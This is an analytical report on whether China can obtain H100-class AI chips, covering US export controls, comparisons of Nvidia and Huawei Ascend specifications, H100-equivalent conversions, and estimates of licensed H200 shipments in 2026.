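# Whether China can obtain H100-class AI chips: gray-market supply, domestic fabrication and Huawei's Ascend

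## The H100, the export rules and the three alternative routes

The H100 is an AI accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models much faster than an ordinary processor can. Nvidia, the American company that designed it, began shipping it in 2022, and the US government barred its sale to China without a licence the same year. Nvidia has since released newer generations, but analysts still use the H100 as a common unit of computing power.

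Chinese companies can lawfully buy some Nvidia chips under licence and rent machines abroad. They also have three possible alternatives to buying H100s from Nvidia's authorised sellers: buy export-controlled chips from gray-market resellers, rely on Chinese factories to make comparable chips, or use Huawei's Ascend line of accelerators.

### Why one chip is not enough

Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers as the model processes a huge amount of text. The adjustments are calculated through multiplications and additions, most of which can run in parallel, so developers split the work among many chips.

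Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ operations. One H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a run might use 40 per cent of that capacity. A single chip would then need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 8,000 years. With 30,000 chips, the same run would take a little over three months if utilisation stayed at 40 per cent, but it tends to fall as chips are added. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, says training a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) takes tens of thousands of chips, and that at this scale the chips spend more of their time waiting for data from one another.

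### What is inside an accelerator

"Chip" can mean either a die or a finished accelerator, and estimates go wrong when they confuse the two. A die is a rectangle cut from a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory has printed circuits. A finished accelerator is a package that holds one or more processor dies and their memory. Epoch AI explains that a single processor die cannot grow much beyond 850 square millimetres, so designers of newer accelerators place several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell, a later generation than the H100, has two large dies in each package, as does Huawei's Ascend 910C. A million Ascend dies are therefore enough for at most half a million 910C accelerators.

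The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers stack dies of ordinary working memory (DRAM) and place the stack beside the processor. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with very fine wiring, which provides thousands of short parallel paths for data. Without this arrangement, data would reach the processor too slowly and leave it idle much of the time.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, named in nanometres, such as "7 nm". A smaller number means denser transistors, so the same area of silicon can do more arithmetic. The number is now only a label and does not measure any particular part of the transistor. Foundries are companies that manufacture chips to other companies' designs, and their factories are called fabs.

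### Who makes what

Nvidia designs its accelerators but owns no fabs. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading foundry, fabricates the processor dies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the HBM. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), many end users buy not from Nvidia but through server makers, system integrators, distributors and other intermediaries. An accelerator may pass through several companies before it is used, and it can leave the authorised channel at each resale.

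Huawei's supply chain is organized the same way. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, fabricates processor dies for them. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, has begun to supply HBM. Huawei also builds the chips into its own large systems.

Much of the hardware in the chips Huawei has delivered so far was made outside China. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, which found processor dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI says Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both during 2024 and 2025, and it projects from its model that the stockpile will run out in 2026. Past Ascend output is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make by themselves.

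### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the country's export rules for chips. It first restricted AI accelerators through instructions to particular companies. The restrictions on the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, date to August 2022, according to a summary of Nvidia's annual report published on the blog longform.social.

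The general rule, covering chips and chipmaking tools, followed on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to send China any chip above set performance limits, or any computer containing one, with a presumption of denial in most cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the rule, gives the aim as keeping advanced computing out of China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and out of intelligence gathering and mass surveillance. The rule also covered chips made outside the United States with American technology, software or tools. Without that provision, it would have missed most of the chips it targeted, because Nvidia's accelerators are made in Taiwan.

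The other half of the rule dealt with manufacturing. If China could not buy such chips it might make them, so the Bureau restricted the equipment too. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), set the thresholds by what a fab produces:

- processor and other logic chips with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors at 16 or 14 nm or below
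- DRAM at a half-pitch (half the spacing between its repeated features) of 18 nm or less
- flash storage chips of 128 layers or more

Licence applications for Chinese-owned fabs above any of these thresholds faced a presumption of denial, while the Bureau would judge those for plants owned by multinationals case by case. The first threshold matters for SMIC, and the second for any Chinese company that wants to make HBM, because HBM is made of DRAM. The Bureau also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese plants make advanced chips, even when they could not establish the chips' final use. It argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it hard to tell where a given item would end up.

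The 2022 limits took account of both how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links, which it could lawfully sell in China. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) that link speed would no longer count. To prevent further workarounds, it also added a limit on performance density, which relates a chip's performance to the area of its silicon. Officials said the new limit would catch the A800 and H800, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. Without the link test, slower links also no longer exempted these chips, whose calculating speed Nvidia had left largely unchanged.

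The 2023 package also targeted ways around the controls. It extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever in the world their subsidiaries took delivery. Exports to a number of third countries also needed a licence, with a presumption of approval, because buyers had reportedly used such countries to divert chips. The package gave foundries a list of warning signs to help them recognise restricted Chinese designs submitted by customers.

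Counting China's legally imported chips requires knowing when the export rules took effect as well as what they limited. An H800 could lawfully enter Shanghai in the summer of 2023, but a year later it needed a licence. Advance notice of a rule also affects the count. When some companies asked for longer lead times, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key tools and stockpile components.

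By December 2024, Huawei and other Chinese designers had their own accelerators but depended on imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM). That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) openly targeted this dependence to slow China's efforts to make its own advanced AI chips. The rule controlled memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area, which covered every HBM stack then in production. The Bureau used a ratio so that designers could not avoid the rule by using more, smaller stacks.

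The control covers HBM shipped as a separate part. Memory already packaged with a processor falls under the limits for processors instead. The rule took effect on 2 December, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions, and Huawei kept whatever it had bought before then. Epoch AI expects Huawei to build several hundred thousand 910Cs in 2026, using HBM smuggled in 2025 and the rest of its Samsung stock.

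The same package tightened the controls on manufacturing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announces controls on 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, along with 140 additions to the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to ship controlled goods to organisations on this list. The additions include Chinese fabs, toolmakers and investment companies.

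After the H800, Nvidia designed the H20 for China. Its arithmetic was slow enough to pass the 2023 limits, but its memory was still fast, which suits it to running trained models. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed an export licence. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a stock-exchange filing that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The government's stated concern was that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. Five days later, according to MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025), officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The government granted some licences that August.

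President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below set limits on processing power and memory bandwidth. It gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples and also covers less advanced chips. The H100 is below both limits, so an exporter could now apply to sell it too.

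In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, defended the change on commercial grounds, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule still places conditions on these sales. Exports to China must not delay orders from American customers or take foundry capacity away from them, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to users in the United States. Buyers must screen those who use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

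The opening is also narrower than the headlines suggested, because it covers only exports from the United States. A dealer re-exporting an H200 from Singapore to China still faces a presumption of denial, as does a Chinese company that wants one for a data centre in Malaysia. Exports that qualify are reviewed case by case and can still be refused. An analyst needs to check reports that China "can now buy" the H200 against the number of licences the government has granted and the number of chips that have entered China under them.

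### What it would mean to replace the H100

The question is whether other distributors, domestic fabrication or Huawei's Ascend could supply Chinese users with H100s or comparable chips, in what number and at what cost. The unanswered part of that question differs for each route.

Diverted H100s perform like any other H100, but they are hard to count because their sellers hide them. China's chip factories are visible, but their useful output is not. SMIC cannot simply copy the H100, because it has neither Nvidia's design files nor TSMC's manufacturing process. It can make processor dies to Chinese designs, so its useful output depends on how many it makes and what share of them work. Huawei's Ascend chips use these dies, but they also need memory, packaging, fast links and software before they can take over an H100's work. Epoch AI estimates that the newest model, the Ascend 950, has roughly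 half the H100's performance.

The last two routes overlap. Dies that SMIC makes for Huawei go into Ascend chips, so adding "chips from SMIC" to "chips from Huawei" counts them twice.

Chip counts also need a unit, usually the H100-equivalent, which converts any mixture of chips into the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic rate. Two chips with half the H100's speed count as one H100-equivalent, but they still need two sets of memory and links. The unit also doesn't measure how well the software keeps the chips busy. The total cost is well above the purchase price because it includes the premium a smuggler charges, the extra electricity for less efficient chips, and the months of engineers' work to move programs from Nvidia's software, CUDA, to Huawei's, CANN. Buyers also risk having no manufacturer to call when a machine breaks.

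Much of the public argument about whether the export controls work confuses getting some chips with getting enough to train frontier models. A university group can do useful research on a single server with eight accelerators. A company that runs an existing model for customers can spread requests across many machines of different makes in different cities. For these users, getting a few hundred H100s from a reseller is a success, and controls that don't prevent it have failed in that respect.

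Chips for frontier training are harder to supply in small batches. In the calculation above, 1,000 H100s would need about eight years for the run that 30,000 finish in a little over three months, and the resulting model would be obsolete by then. One developer must have all the chips at the same time, with links fast enough for them to work together on a single run. A national total of 100,000 accelerators does not meet that need if they are scattered among several hundred owners.

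Developers outside China also now train on chips much faster than the H100, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's accelerators to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. China could therefore obtain a large amount of H100-class computing power and still have less than frontier AI development requires by then.

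## Choosing a measure of what counts as H100-class

A count of H100-class chips depends on how the analyst compares one chip with another. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for example, exchanges data with its memory slightly faster than the H100 but performs about half as many calculations per second. US export officials and most researchers who estimate China's total computing power compare chips mainly by calculations per second. That measure works reasonably well for training models but can be badly wrong for running them for users.

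### Specifications of ten accelerators

Chipmakers state arithmetic rates in teraFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second on numbers that can have a fractional part (floating-point numbers). One petaFLOPS is a thousand teraFLOPS. Memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can move to or from its memory each second, and link speed is how much it can exchange with neighbouring accelerators each second.

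| Chip | Year | FP16 (teraFLOPS) | FP8 (teraFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed, both directions (GB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | – | 80 | 2.0 | 600 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 700 |
| Nvidia H800 | 2023 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 | 700 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 148 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | 400 |
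| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 700 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,800 | 1,100–1,400 |
| Ascend 910B | 2022 | 280–400 | – | 32–64 | 0.8–1.6 | 392 | – |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 780–800 | – | 128 | 3.2 | 784 | – |
| Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 425–486 | 804–919 | 112–128 | 1.4–1.6 | up to 2,000 | up to 600 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 425–547 | 804–1,034 | 96–144 | 4.0 | 1,680–2,000 | – |

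A dash means that the chip lacks the format or that the figure is missing. Most of the ranges cover several versions of a chip. The 910B ranges come from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that reviewed Huawei's technical documents. The 910C's memory and link figures, and the higher of its two arithmetic rates, come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

The H100's arithmetic rates in the table are half those on Nvidia's product page, which advertises 1,979 teraFLOPS for FP16 and 3,958 for FP8. According to a footnote in Nvidia's H100 datasheet (2024), the advertised rates assume sparsity, and the rates without it are half as high. Sparsity is a hardware shortcut that skips multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern. Large training runs do not normally use it, so analysts work with the "dense" rate. The 910C's 800 teraFLOPS is 81 per cent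 of the H100's dense FP16 rate but 40 per cent of the advertised one.

Link speeds are also easy to compare incorrectly. Nvidia adds the two directions together, while some descriptions of the 910C give about 400 GB/s, which covers only one direction. Counting both directions, the 910C's links run at 784 GB/s and the H100's at 900 GB/s.

Some of Huawei's products also fall short of what it announced. In the Huawei keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Eric Xu (2025) announced 1 petaFLOPS of FP8 for both versions of the Ascend 950, and 144 GB of memory for the 950DT. Huawei's specification for a 64-chip 950DT cabinet lists 58.8 petaFLOPS in total, or 919 teraFLOPS per chip, with 96 GB each. For an eight-chip server, Huawei lists 6.43 petaFLOPS, or 804 teraFLOPS per chip, which is about a fifth less than Xu announced.

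The cabinet uses about 100 kilowatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per accelerator. The per-accelerator figure is not comparable to the 700 watts in the H100's row, because it includes power for 16 ordinary processors and other equipment, while the H100 figure covers the accelerator alone.

An analyst can check some peak rates by recalculating them from the chip's specifications. CSET multiplied the operations a 910B core performs per clock cycle by the number of cores and the cycles per second, which for one version gives 8,704 × 20 × 1.8 billion, or 313 teraFLOPS. The result matched Huawei's stated performance and exposed an apparent error in the clock speed Huawei had listed. CSET also found that Huawei counted only the units that multiply matrices (grids of numbers) in the original Ascend 910's 320 teraFLOPS, but included a second type of unit in the 910B's 400. That change accounted for about a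 quarter of the apparent improvement.

### Total processing power, the legal measure

The US export rules reduce a chip's arithmetic to one number, total processing power (TPP), which the legal text calls "total processing performance". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the formula:

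TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a factor of 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. A datasheet rate already includes this factor, so the analyst only has to multiply the rate by the bit length.

The H100's score at 16-bit precision is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Its FP8 score is almost the same, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. When a chip's formats produce different scores, the rule uses the highest, and only dense rates count.

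A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest tier of export controls. The H100 scores more than three times that. Huawei's 910C, at 800 × 16 = 12,800, is also well above the threshold, so Nvidia would need a licence to sell a chip with that score to China. The A100, at 4,992, is just above the threshold.

The H20 has a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, about half the threshold. It is also just below 2,400, where a lower tier of control begins for chips with moderate performance density (TPP divided by the area of the processor dies in square millimetres). The H20's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, high enough that a TPP of 2,400 would have brought the chip under control. Nvidia evidently reduced the chip's arithmetic performance to stay below that limit.

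TPP does not measure memory. To qualify for case-by-case review under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on the H200, a chip must have both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. *BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre services company Introl, gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X is much closer to the limits, at 20,800 and 6,000 GB/s, and the B300 exceeds both limits.

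The legal threshold of 4,800 is a poor test of whether a chip is H100-class. The A100 and most versions of the 910B exceed it with less than half the H100's arithmetic rate, and the rule sets no higher threshold that would separate them from the H100.

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

To add up different chips, Epoch AI divides each one's dense FP8 rate by the H100's 1,979 teraFLOPS. The 910C has no native FP8, so Epoch AI divides its FP16 rate by the H100's FP16 rate of 989 teraFLOPS.

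- For the 910C, 800 ÷ 989 = 0.81, so 10,000 chips count as about 8,100 H100e.
- For the 950, 1,000 ÷ 1,979 = 0.51, so 10,000 chips count as about 5,100 H100e.

The factors for the 910C and the 950 are both approximate. Xu's speech gave up to 300 petaFLOPS for a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, or 781 teraFLOPS per chip, which implies a factor of 0.79. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, uses totals that imply 0.77. For 100,000 chips, using 0.77 instead of 0.81 changes the total by only 4,000 H100e. The 950's factor varies more, from 0.41 for its slower versions to 0.52 for its fastest. A forecast that multiplies every 950 by 0.5 may be a fifth too high if Huawei mostly ships the slower versions.

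The factors apply to finished accelerators. For a source that counts 910C dies, the factor is 0.4.

Huawei's 2026 chip, the 950, scores lower than its 2025 chip, the 910C, although the advertised figure rose from 800 teraFLOPS to 1 petaFLOPS. The older figure is for 16-bit numbers and the newer one is for 8-bit numbers, which are easier to process. At 16 bits, even the fastest 950 reaches only 547 teraFLOPS, about two-thirds of the 910C's rate.

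The main physical reason is that the 950 has only 60 per cent as much silicon as the 910C. Epoch AI estimates that the 910C's two dies are about 665 square millimetres each and the 950's about 400. Huawei probably shrank them because smaller dies are easier to make without defects. At the 910C's speed per square millimetre, the 950 would reach about 480 teraFLOPS, slightly less than its actual speed, so Huawei has also improved the design a little.

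The order can reverse for a developer that trains in FP8. An H100 then runs at up to 1,979 teraFLOPS, while a 910C that has to do the same work at 16 bits runs at 800, so it counts as 0.4 of an H100. The faster versions of the 950 do better. The 910C can also calculate with 8-bit whole numbers (INT8). *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper on Huawei's 384-chip system, argues that INT8 can be as efficient as native FP8. But the paper is about running trained models, so its argument does not settle how well INT8 would work for training.

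### Why FP4 figures mislead

The 950 can perform 2 petaFLOPS with 4-bit numbers (FP4). The H100 has no FP4 mode, so the two chips can't be compared at that precision. Comparing the 950's FP4 rate with the H100's 1.98 petaFLOPS in FP8 makes them look equal, although the 950 is doing easier arithmetic. Developers can use FP4 to serve some models more cheaply, but it is less precise, and a chip's FP4 rate does not show how fast it will train a model in FP16 or FP8.

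Huawei's Atlas 350, a plug-in card with a 950PR on it, is an example of how news reports can mix number formats. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* gives the card's FP4 rate as 1.56 petaFLOPS and reports Huawei's claim that it is 2.87 times as fast as the H20. Like the H100, the H20 lacks FP4, and dividing the card's FP4 rate by the H20's FP8 rate would give 5.3. The claimed ratio matches the FP16 rates, 425 teraFLOPS for the card and 148 for the H20, so it is probably a fair 16-bit comparison that was reported alongside a 4-bit figure.

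FP4 also changes the gap between chips that both support it. Epoch AI puts the B300 at 6.75 times the speed of the 950 in FP4, with 13.5 petaFLOPS against 2. In FP8, the gap is 4.5 times, with 4.5 petaFLOPS against about 1. Nvidia gave the B300 extra FP4 capacity, which makes it three times as fast in that format as in FP8. That capacity also raises its TPP to 54,000, from the 36,000 it would have if only FP8 counted. A B300 would be worth 3.4 H100s by TPP, but 2.3 by FP8 speed.

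### How the ranking changes with memory bandwidth

Epoch AI also expresses memory bandwidth as a multiple of the H100's. The table below gives that multiple for the same ten chips, listed by H100e.

| Chip | TPP | H100e | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
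| Ascend 910C | 12,500–12,800 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Ascend 950DT | 6,800–8,750 | 0.4–0.5 | 1.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 6,800–7,780 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Ascend 910B | 4,480–6,400 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,990 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 0.15 | 1.2 |

The H20 ranks last in arithmetic speed but ties with the 950DT for third in memory bandwidth, behind the B300 and H200. A thousand H20s therefore count as 150 H100s by arithmetic speed and about 1,200 by bandwidth.

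Which measure matters depends on how much calculation the chip does with each piece of data it fetches. In training, the chip applies the same stored numbers to thousands of pieces of text at once, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Prefill, the first stage of answering a user, is similar because the chip processes the whole prompt together. In the next stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model from memory again for each token. The CloudMatrix384 paper describes training as limited mostly by calculation and decode as often limited by memory bandwidth.

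A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), stored at 8 bits each, fills 70 GB. To generate each new token for a single user, the chip must read all 70 GB and perform about 140 billion operations. An H100 can do enough arithmetic for some 14,000 tokens a second, but it can read the model from memory only 48 times a second, which limits it to 48 tokens a second. The same limit is 57 for the H20 and only 23 for a 950PR with the faster memory.

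Companies that serve many people handle requests in groups, so that one reading of the model produces a token for each user in the group. The H20 loses its advantage in large groups because its computing speed limits it to about 2,100 tokens a second in total, which the H100 exceeds once the group has more than about 44 users. This calculation leaves out the record of each conversation, which the chip must also store and read as it generates tokens. Long conversations favor the H20 because they make bandwidth important again, and because it has 26 GB of memory left after loading the model, compared with the H100's 10 GB. ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving users, which is plausible for small groups and long conversations but wrong for large groups with short conversations.

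Huawei has divided its 950 line the same way. Xu presented the 950PR, which has slower memory, as a chip for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT as a chip for decode and training. The two use the same processor die and have similar H100e scores, so a total in H100e treats them as nearly interchangeable, even though the 950PR has less than half the 950DT's memory bandwidth.

Price can change the comparison again. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei has not published a price for the 950DT, so these ratios depend on Epoch AI's assumption.

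### Which measure to use

For training capacity, H100e calculated from dense FP16 or FP8 rates is the most useful single figure, but bandwidth also matters. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that faster memory allows developers to train larger models and use chips more efficiently. A count of H100-class chips should therefore also take account of memory bandwidth and link speed. The H200 qualifies on all three measures. The H800 falls short only on link speed, which is less than half the H100's, a handicap in large training runs. The 910C's specifications come close, with about 80 per cent of the H100's arithmetic rate, 96 per cent of its memory bandwidth and 87 per cent of its link speed. The 950DT has faster memory and links than the H100, but it would take about two to match one H100's arithmetic rate. The H20 is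 too slow at arithmetic to qualify.

For serving users, memory bandwidth and memory size are better guides to decode performance, and arithmetic speed is a better guide to prefill performance. An analyst who has only an H100e total should at least find out how many of the chips are H20s, because H20s are far more useful to a company running a chatbot than their H100e score suggests.

All these measures are upper limits, because a chip reaches its peak rate only when every arithmetic unit is busy in every cycle. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall further short of their peak than Nvidia's, because CANN is less mature than CUDA. ChinaTalk treats it as an open question whether Chinese accelerators even meet their promised specifications. The 910C's figure of 0.8 is therefore more likely to overstate than understate the chip's practical performance relative to an H100 for a Chinese developer.

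## Counting lawful supply: licensed chips and computing rented abroad

Chinese companies have lawfully bought Nvidia accelerators every year since the controls began, and they also rent time on accelerators in other countries. Published figures for this supply vary widely, although it should be the easiest to count because companies report revenue and governments keep licence records. In 2026, figures for the H200 alone ranged from a "trivial" quantity to more than two million chips. Most of these figures were reasonable, but they described different stages of supply, from an order to a machine running in a data centre.

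### Chips sold before 2026

Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 in China until late 2023, and the chips it sold by then still count toward China's computing power in 2026. Nvidia reports revenue rather than the number of each model sold, so analysts have to estimate the mix. The mix matters because 100,000 H800s equal 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), while 100,000 A800s, which have the A100's arithmetic rate, equal about 32,000.

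Nvidia then sold about $18 billion of H20s to China before the licence requirement of April 2025, or some 220,000 H100e. At 0.15 H100e per chip, that is almost 1.5 million H20s, at about $12,300 each. If H20s had sold for twice as much, either the revenue figure or the H100e figure would have to be wrong.

The same 1.5 million chips equal about 1.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth, so the H100e figure greatly understates how much they added to China's capacity for running models.

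According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the nearly 300,000 H100e of documented smuggling equals roughly a quarter of what China had bought legally or made at home by the end of 2025. That implies about 1.2 million H100e of lawful and domestic supply. H20s would be less than a fifth of it, and the rest would be earlier Nvidia chips, other lawful imports and Chinese accelerators.

### The H200 from application to delivery

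The January 2026 rule capped H200 exports to China at half the volume shipped to American users. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, calculated from past sales that the cap would allow between 787,000 and one million chips. By then, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million.

Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and had made about 250,000 more by early March, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for import approvals from Beijing. If it sold none of the stock elsewhere, about 950,000 chips were available. Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in mid-March that production for China would restart.

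The licence records came out only in November, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released them. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. The tables, dated 11 May, mark these transactions "Approved, not shipped".

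The total of 879,000 chips includes both Nvidia and AMD products. Among the entries that EconoTimes lists, Nvidia had approval to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. AMD had approval to sell 75,000 each to the ride-hailing company DiDi, the video company Kuaishou, a ByteDance subsidiary and a Tencent subsidiary. A report that calls all 879,000 chips "H200s" therefore overcounts H200s by at least 300,000. If the AMD chips were all MI325Xs, 300,000 of them would come to about 390,000 H100e, because the MI325X has 1.3 times the H200's total processing power.

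The entries also show that a company can get more than the reported limit of 75,000 chips per customer by using a subsidiary as a second buyer. ByteDance and Tencent each reach 150,000 this way, buying from both manufacturers.

Two months after the date on those tables, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told the same committee that "very few" chips had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong. He called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). An analyst who had added 879,000 chips to China's total that summer would have overcounted by almost that many.

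By then the obstacle was Beijing's approval. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes August deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese permits that left most of each company's US-licensed allowance outside the mainland. In July, the technology publication The Information had reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total.

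In early November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, citing two people familiar with the matter (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). One source said that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips in recent months. Smaller quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries.

### Turning revenue into chips

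These reports can be checked against Nvidia's accounts. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as chief executive the week before, said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. The Hopper generation includes the H100, H200 and H20. She added that Nvidia was no longer shipping them to China and did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

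To convert the revenue, an analyst needs the price Nvidia received. IFP reports that Chinese buyers were offered H200s at around $27,000 each.

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 = about 89,000 chips

At one H100e per H200, that is also about 89,000 H100e. Because Kessler described earlier deliveries as trivial and Kress said shipments had stopped, this quarter probably contains nearly all of Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China so far.

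The price could be too high or too low. The United States charges a 25 per cent tariff on these chips when they enter the country on their way to China. If Nvidia passes the tariff on to buyers, it takes in nearly $34,000 per chip, and the count falls to 71,000. Revenue from "Hopper data centre products" might also include networking equipment, which would lower the count, or some H20s, which would raise the number of chips and reduce their H100e.

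Using a Chinese resale price would be a worse mistake. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university purchase in October at 437,350 yuan per card, or roughly $65,000. Dividing Nvidia's revenue by that figure gives only 37,000 chips, which is too low because most of the difference between $27,000 and $65,000 went to intermediaries.

Nvidia's recorded revenue is also hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips are worth $16.2 billion, almost seven times that revenue. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so every one of those chips should have had a licence. But after subtracting AMD's 300,000, the approvals up to May cover at most about 580,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia may have sent chips to Hong Kong that it still owned and had not yet booked as sales, and the Bureau may have issued more licences after May. Alternatively,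 the two sources may have overstated the number. Until there is a document that settles this, it is best to treat the 600,000 as a reported stock whose ownership is uncertain.

The published figures line up as follows:

| Stage | Chips | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied for in Washington | 3.4 million | Nvidia and AMD | EconoTimes |
| Ordered | over 2 million | H200, by January | IFP |
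| Available | about 950,000 | H200, in stock or newly made by March | IFP |
| Approved in Washington | over 879,000 | Nvidia and AMD, by May | EconoTimes |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | H200, November | AsiaOne |
| Expected approvals in Beijing | under 200,000 | H200, reported in July | AsiaOne |
| Sold under licence | 70,000–90,000 | H200, if all the revenue came from it | calculated from Nvidia's revenue |
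| Delivered to large mainland companies | perhaps 30,000–50,000 | H200, assuming "several" means three to five | calculated from AsiaOne |
| Installed and running | no figure | – | – |

The last few rows matter most for computing power inside China. Prices support the low numbers. Several hundred thousand new chips would probably have pushed prices down, but one of Reuters' sources said an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier.

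After delivery, a company still has to put the chips into servers and connect them to power, cooling and a network. A chip outside the mainland may still be in use, since its owner could run it in a Hong Kong data centre. The AMD figures remain incomplete because the licence tables list approvals but not deliveries.

The largest lawful order of 2026 may not be for H100-class chips. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, for over $35 billion. If compliance means a total processing power below 4,800, each card equals at most 0.3 H100e, and 3 million cards equal at most about 900,000 H100e. They could be useful for running models. So far they have only been ordered, and the H200's history is a good reason not to count them until they arrive.

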